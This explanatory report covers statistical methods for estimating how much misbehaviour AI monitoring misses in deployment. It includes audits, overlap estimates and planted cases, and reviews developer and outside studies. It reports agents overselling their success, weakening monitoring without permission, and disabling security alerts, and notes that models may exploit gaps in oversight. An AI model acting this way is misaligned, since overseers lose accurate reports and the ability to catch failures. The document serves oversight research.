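The 60% estimate depends on just two misses. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 per 10,000 transcripts, or 24 to 722 misses in total. Recall could therefore be between 29% and 93%, a range that includes every estimate made so far for the invented agent.

A larger random sample would make the recall estimate more precise, but the reviewers would have to read roughly 300,000 transcripts to get it to within about 5 points either way. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours.

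The developer can find misses much faster by having a second monitor rank the transcripts that raised no alert. Suppose reviewers read the 1,000 transcripts it ranks most suspicious and find 150 misses, then read a random 10,000 of the remaining 998,000 and find none.

The monitor caught 300 cases and missed at least 150, so its recall is at most 300 ÷ 450, or 67%. The lower limit depends on how many misses the random sample could have overlooked. If 3 in every 10,000 of the remaining transcripts were misses, a random sample of 10,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the remaining transcripts contain at most about 299 misses, and that recall is at least 300 ÷ 749, or 40%.

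| Invented audit | Transcripts read | Misses found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | 1,000 | 0 | Appears to be 100% |
| Alerts and a random 10,000 others | 11,000 | 2 | 60% (29 to 93%) |
| Alerts, the 1,000 others ranked highest, and a random 10,000 of the rest | 12,000 | 150 | Between 40 and 67% |

By reviewing an extra 1,000 transcripts, the developer can rule out the pooled test figure of 71.3%. At that recall there would be at most 121 misses, and the reviewers have already found 150. The reweighted 60.6% is still possible. If recall depends only on the length of the reasoning, as in one of the earlier examples, less than about 44% of the misbehaviour in deployment can come with long reasoning.

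The upper limit of 67% is a direct count for these million transcripts. To predict recall on the next million, the developer would treat the 300 and 150 as a sample, which gives a 95% interval of 62 to 71%. The interval would be wider if many of the cases came from the same few customers. The test figure of 71.3% also has sampling error, with an interval of 66 to 76%. The audit therefore shows that the test figure is too high for this traffic, but sampling error in the test, rather than bias, may explain the difference.

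These limits are valid even if the second monitor is poor. A poor monitor would rank few misses near the top, which would only make the range wide. The random sample is the only protection against misbehaviour that neither monitor scores as suspicious. If the reviewers had found a single miss in it, the lower limit would have dropped from 40% to 32%. If they read 40,000 more and found none, the lower limit would rise to 59%.

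### Errors by the reviewers

Reviewers make mistakes too, but some cancel out. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the misbehaviour they read, whether or not there was an alert, the true numbers of caught and missed cases are both a quarter higher than reported, so their ratio doesn't change.

Reviewers who can see the monitor's verdict will probably be less even-handed. They may look harder at transcripts that raised an alert and skim the others. Suppose they recognise 95% of the misbehaviour in transcripts with an alert and 70% in the rest. The monitor then caught about 316 cases and missed at least 214, so the upper limit on recall falls from 67% to 60%. The developer can reduce this problem by mixing the two kinds of transcript and hiding the verdicts.

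False accusations matter most in the random sample. If reviewers wrongly mark one clean transcript in 5,000 as misbehaviour, they will report about two misses in a random 10,000 even if the monitor missed nothing. The 60% estimate from the first audit could then be due entirely to reviewer error. The ranked audit is less vulnerable because the same error rate would produce less than one false miss among the 1,000 transcripts ranked highest, although reviewers may make more errors on suspicious-looking transcripts than on ordinary ones. In both audits, a second person should check every apparent miss.

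Misbehaviour that nobody can recognise from the transcript is harder to deal with. Reviewers who rely on the agent's reasoning, like the graders in OpenAI's deployment simulation, will tend to miss the same cases as the monitor, which makes recall look too high. Where possible, they should check file histories, access logs and other records that the agent didn't write.

### Using the overlap between two monitors

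The second monitor can also help estimate how many cases nobody found. Suppose that 200 of the 300 misbehaving transcripts the first monitor caught also scored above the cut-off for the second monitor's 1,000 highest-ranked transcripts. The second monitor then found 350 cases in all, including these 200. If those 350 are typical of all misbehaviour, the first monitor's recall is 200 ÷ 350, or 57%, and the total number of cases is 300 ÷ 0.571, or 525. The reviewers know of 450, so 75 would remain undiscovered.

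Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. The method assumes that being caught once doesn't change an animal's chance of being caught again.

Two monitors that read the same text will probably break that assumption, because both find blatant cases easy and subtle ones hard. Suppose each catches 90% of blatant misbehaviour and 30% of subtle misbehaviour, and the two kinds are equally common. Each monitor's true recall is then 60%. If their misses are independent within each kind, they will both catch the same 45% of cases, so the overlap estimate of recall is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. An overlap estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, unless the second monitor uses different evidence, such as system records.

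### Splitting the error into its parts

Labelling the audited cases for awareness gives the developer figures that reweighting had to assume. Suppose the awareness detector labels nine of the 450 known cases aware, and the monitor caught eight of those. If the 75 undiscovered cases are all unaware, the result is:

| Invented audit | Labelled aware | Labelled unaware | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the monitor | 8 | 292 | 300 |
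| Missed, found by reviewers | 1 | 149 | 150 |
| Missed, estimated from the overlap | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Recall | 89% | 57% | 57% |

The test figure of 71.3% is then about 14 points too high. Aware transcripts make up 37.5% of the misbehaviour in the test but only 1.7% in deployment, so by the earlier formula the composition bias is (0.375 − 0.017) × 30, or 10.7 points. The other 3.4 points are within-group bias, almost all of which arises because the monitor caught 60% of unaware cases in the test and only 57% in deployment.

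The composition bias of 10.7 points is much more certain than the within-group bias of 3.4 points. The within-group bias would be about −6 points if there were no undiscovered cases, and about +20 if there were 299 undiscovered cases, all unaware. The composition bias stays close to 11 points in both scenarios. The audit therefore supports the adjustment for awareness fairly well, but it can't show whether the adjusted figure of about 60% is too high or too low.

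### Planting known cases

A developer can also add transcripts of known misbehaviour to the production stream and count how many raise an alert. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The developer knows the right answer for each planted transcript and can plant as many as it likes.

However, planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Suppose the developer plants 200 cases and the monitor catches 170. Recall is then 85%, with a 95% interval of 79 to 89%. In the audit, recall on real misbehaviour was at most 67%, so the planted cases are not typical of real misbehaviour. They have the same weakness as the original test, because someone had to decide what misbehaviour looks like.

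Planting cases based on real incidents should help. OpenAI built evaluations from its long-running model's failures and found that better performance on them led to safer behaviour in production. But a developer can only copy the incidents it knows about, and it finds many of those because a monitor raised an alert. Verification bias can therefore carry over into these tests.

Planted cases are better for checking the rest of the process. If the monitor raises an alert on 170 planted cases and the reviewers confirm only 150, the reviewers wrongly dismiss about 12% of the real misbehaviour that reaches them. The 300 confirmed alerts in the audit might then represent 340 cases, which would raise the upper limit on recall to 69%. Planting the same cases every month can also show that something in the process has broken. If the monitor's recall on them falls from 85% to 60%, a change in the agent's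 behaviour can't be the cause, because the cases are the same.

### Keeping the alert threshold the same

Recall in production can be compared with recall in the test only if the monitor uses the same alert threshold in both. At the threshold used in the invented test, the monitor raised an alert on 3.9% of clean transcripts. At that rate, a million production transcripts would produce about 39,000 false alerts, and a developer without the staff to read them would probably raise the threshold.

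The developer in the invented example did not change the threshold and still had only 700 false alerts, a rate of 0.07%. That is plausible, because most customers' requests give an agent less opportunity for misconduct than tasks designed to tempt it. But raising the threshold could produce the same count, and the audit result would then have a quite different meaning.

If the scores of clean and misbehaving test transcripts follow normal curves of equal width, raising the threshold enough to cut the test's false alert rate from 3.9% to 0.07% would also cut recall from 71.3% to about 19%. An audited recall of 40 to 67% would then be far higher than the test predicted, and the developer would conclude that the test underestimated the monitor. However, the same audit at an unchanged threshold shows that the test overestimated it.

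The simplest remedy is to store the monitor's score for every transcript and calculate test recall at the production threshold. The monitor also needs to receive the same instructions and the same part of the transcript in both settings. If it receives whole transcripts in the test but only the last part of long sessions in production, it is in effect a different monitor.

### What developers have published

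Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its staff's use of its models. It covers automated offline monitoring of transcripts, done after the event, evaluations of that monitoring, and safeguards that block actions. The monitoring supports one of the report's main claims, that catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment would probably be mitigated.

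An evaluation of an offline monitor measures recall on the cases the evaluators used. It measures production recall only if those cases include misbehavior the monitor missed in real traffic, found by a method that doesn't depend on the monitor's alerts. Anyone relying on a catch rate from a company's risk report should therefore find out where the misbehaving transcripts came from. Anthropic itself warns, as Kumari reports, that models may understand how they are overseen better than its researchers believe. If so, there is less reason to be confident that models can't exploit gaps in monitoring.

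Outside review doesn't necessarily show whether the estimate is accurate. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only a written report can assess a company's argument, but they can't read a random sample of transcripts and count the misses.

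Coverage matters as well as recall, because a monitor can't catch misbehaviour in sessions it doesn't read. If a monitor has 60% recall on the sessions it reads, and those sessions contain 80% of the misbehaviour, it catches 48% of the total. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has expanded offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

OpenAI also monitors the agents it uses internally and publishes individual cases under a misalignment reporting framework. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. Such reports help explain how failures happen, but they can't be used to estimate recall because they don't show how many similar cases went unnoticed. OpenAI also notes that safeguards that block an action prevent it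 from seeing what the model would otherwise have done, and that its researchers' work may differ from other people's.

OpenAI has also reported how often a monitor flagged metagaming that people then confirmed: in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal Codex traffic, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These are rates of confirmed alerts, like the 300 in a million in the invented audit. If the reviewers were right, these rates are lower limits on how often metagaming occurred, but they don't measure how much the monitor missed.

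*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from outside these companies, examined 8,600 real coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. A language model judged whether each agent had oversold its success or had weakened the monitoring or review of its work without permission (monitor evasion). It found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

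These are incident rates, not recall. Because the judge is itself a monitor in the sense used here, measuring recall would require an independent count of the cases it missed. The researchers focused mostly on avoiding false positives. They read cases the judge had rated severe, rewrote its instructions, and had a second model argue that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. These checks make the reported cases more trustworthy but can't recover any the judge missed. The researchers also compared the judge's verdicts with hand labels on a small set of transcripts, and a larger set could provide an estimate of recall.

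The definition of a severe case also makes the data harder to reuse. A session could count as severe because of its consequences or because the misbehaviour was flagrant, and one sign of flagrant misbehaviour was reasoning that showed the agent knew its claim was false. Such cases would be unusually easy to detect with a monitor that reads the reasoning, so its recall could be higher on severe cases than on misbehaviour in general. Cases that qualified because of their consequences would give a fairer test.

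The rates do suggest that an audit of coding agents could need far fewer transcripts than the invented one. If 1.9% of sessions contain the misbehaviour of interest, about 17,000 randomly chosen sessions would contain the roughly 320 cases needed, by Anglin's calculation, to estimate a recall of about 70%. The invented agent misbehaves in about one transcript in 2,000, so finding as many cases would take more than 600,000 transcripts. A recall figure based on a random sample of real transcripts that raised no alert would be more useful than any of these rates, but few developers, if any, seem to have published one.

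### OpenAI's comparison of a test with Codex use

OpenAI has compared a test directly with production, although it measured the agents' behaviour rather than a monitor's recall. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. By "gap" they mean how much better or worse a model does in a test than when it faces a similar choice in real use.

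According to Infobae, the test was called "Respect warnings", and the production decisions came from anonymised Codex records. All six models did worse in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They stated that they were being evaluated in more than half of the test cases and in fewer than a quarter of the real ones.

The direction of the gap was unexpected. People usually worry that a model will behave well when it recognises a test and worse when it doesn't, and OpenAI calls the result somewhat surprising for that reason. The explanation may lie in what the models thought the test was for:

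| What the model thought was being tested | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whether it respects warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Whether it resists prompt injection (the opposite) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

A prompt injection attack hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or file. A model that thinks it is being tested for resistance to such attacks has a reason to ignore an unexpected warning, and ignoring the warning counts as a failure in this test. The models that most often stated an incorrect objective also had the largest gaps.

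These comparisons could reflect other differences between the attempts, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the correct or incorrect objective shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions. This is good evidence that beliefs about the objective affect behaviour in the test, but weaker evidence that they explain the whole gap, because even the models that guessed correctly failed in 38.7% of attempts. The test and production cases also match only approximately, and six models are too few to establish a general pattern.

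The result casts doubt on treating awareness as a yes-or-no label when estimating monitorability. Two transcripts can both be labelled aware even though one model is trying to respect a warning and the other is trying to ignore it. Reweighting by awareness also assumes that the ratio of misbehaviour rates between aware and unaware transcripts is the same in deployment as in the test. That assumption could easily fail if aware models often guess the wrong objective in the test but not in deployment.

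The cause of a failure may also affect how easy it is to catch. A model that mistakes a warning for an attack may say so in its reasoning and then openly ignore the warning. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures caused by mistaken beliefs about the objective and 55% of other failures. If mistaken beliefs cause half of the failures in a test but a tenth of those in production, recall is 72.5% in the test and 58.5% in production. The test would overestimate production recall by 14 points, even though the models behaved worse in the test.

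A test can still be useful when models behave differently in production. The models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production, so the test helped to rank them. A monitorability test might likewise identify the better of two monitors while getting the recall of both wrong, but a developer would have to check separately that the ranking holds.

The same design could measure recall. A developer can search its logs for every warning an agent encountered, whether or not the monitor raised an alert, and check the agent's later actions to see whether it respected the warning. Because the search doesn't depend on alerts, it avoids verification bias for this type of misbehaviour. The developer can then run the same monitor at the same threshold on the failures from both settings and calculate the difference in recall.

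With 100 failures in each setting and recalls of about 71% and 60%, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 13 points either way, too wide to distinguish an 11-point bias from none. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 680 independent failures in each setting. The result would apply only to ignored warnings, and the developer would need a different search for misbehaviour that doesn't start with a visible warning.

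<!-- Note for the editor: the remit asks for results from Anthropic's monitoring evaluations and from OpenAI's post on monitoring internal coding agents. None of the supplied pages carries those results, so the section gives no figures for them and does not say whether either reports recall. The 0.01% and 0.03% metagaming rates, and the details of the coding-session study beyond its headline figures, come from pages supplied as "background only". The Begg and Greenes correction is given from general knowledge; please check the 1983 date. -->
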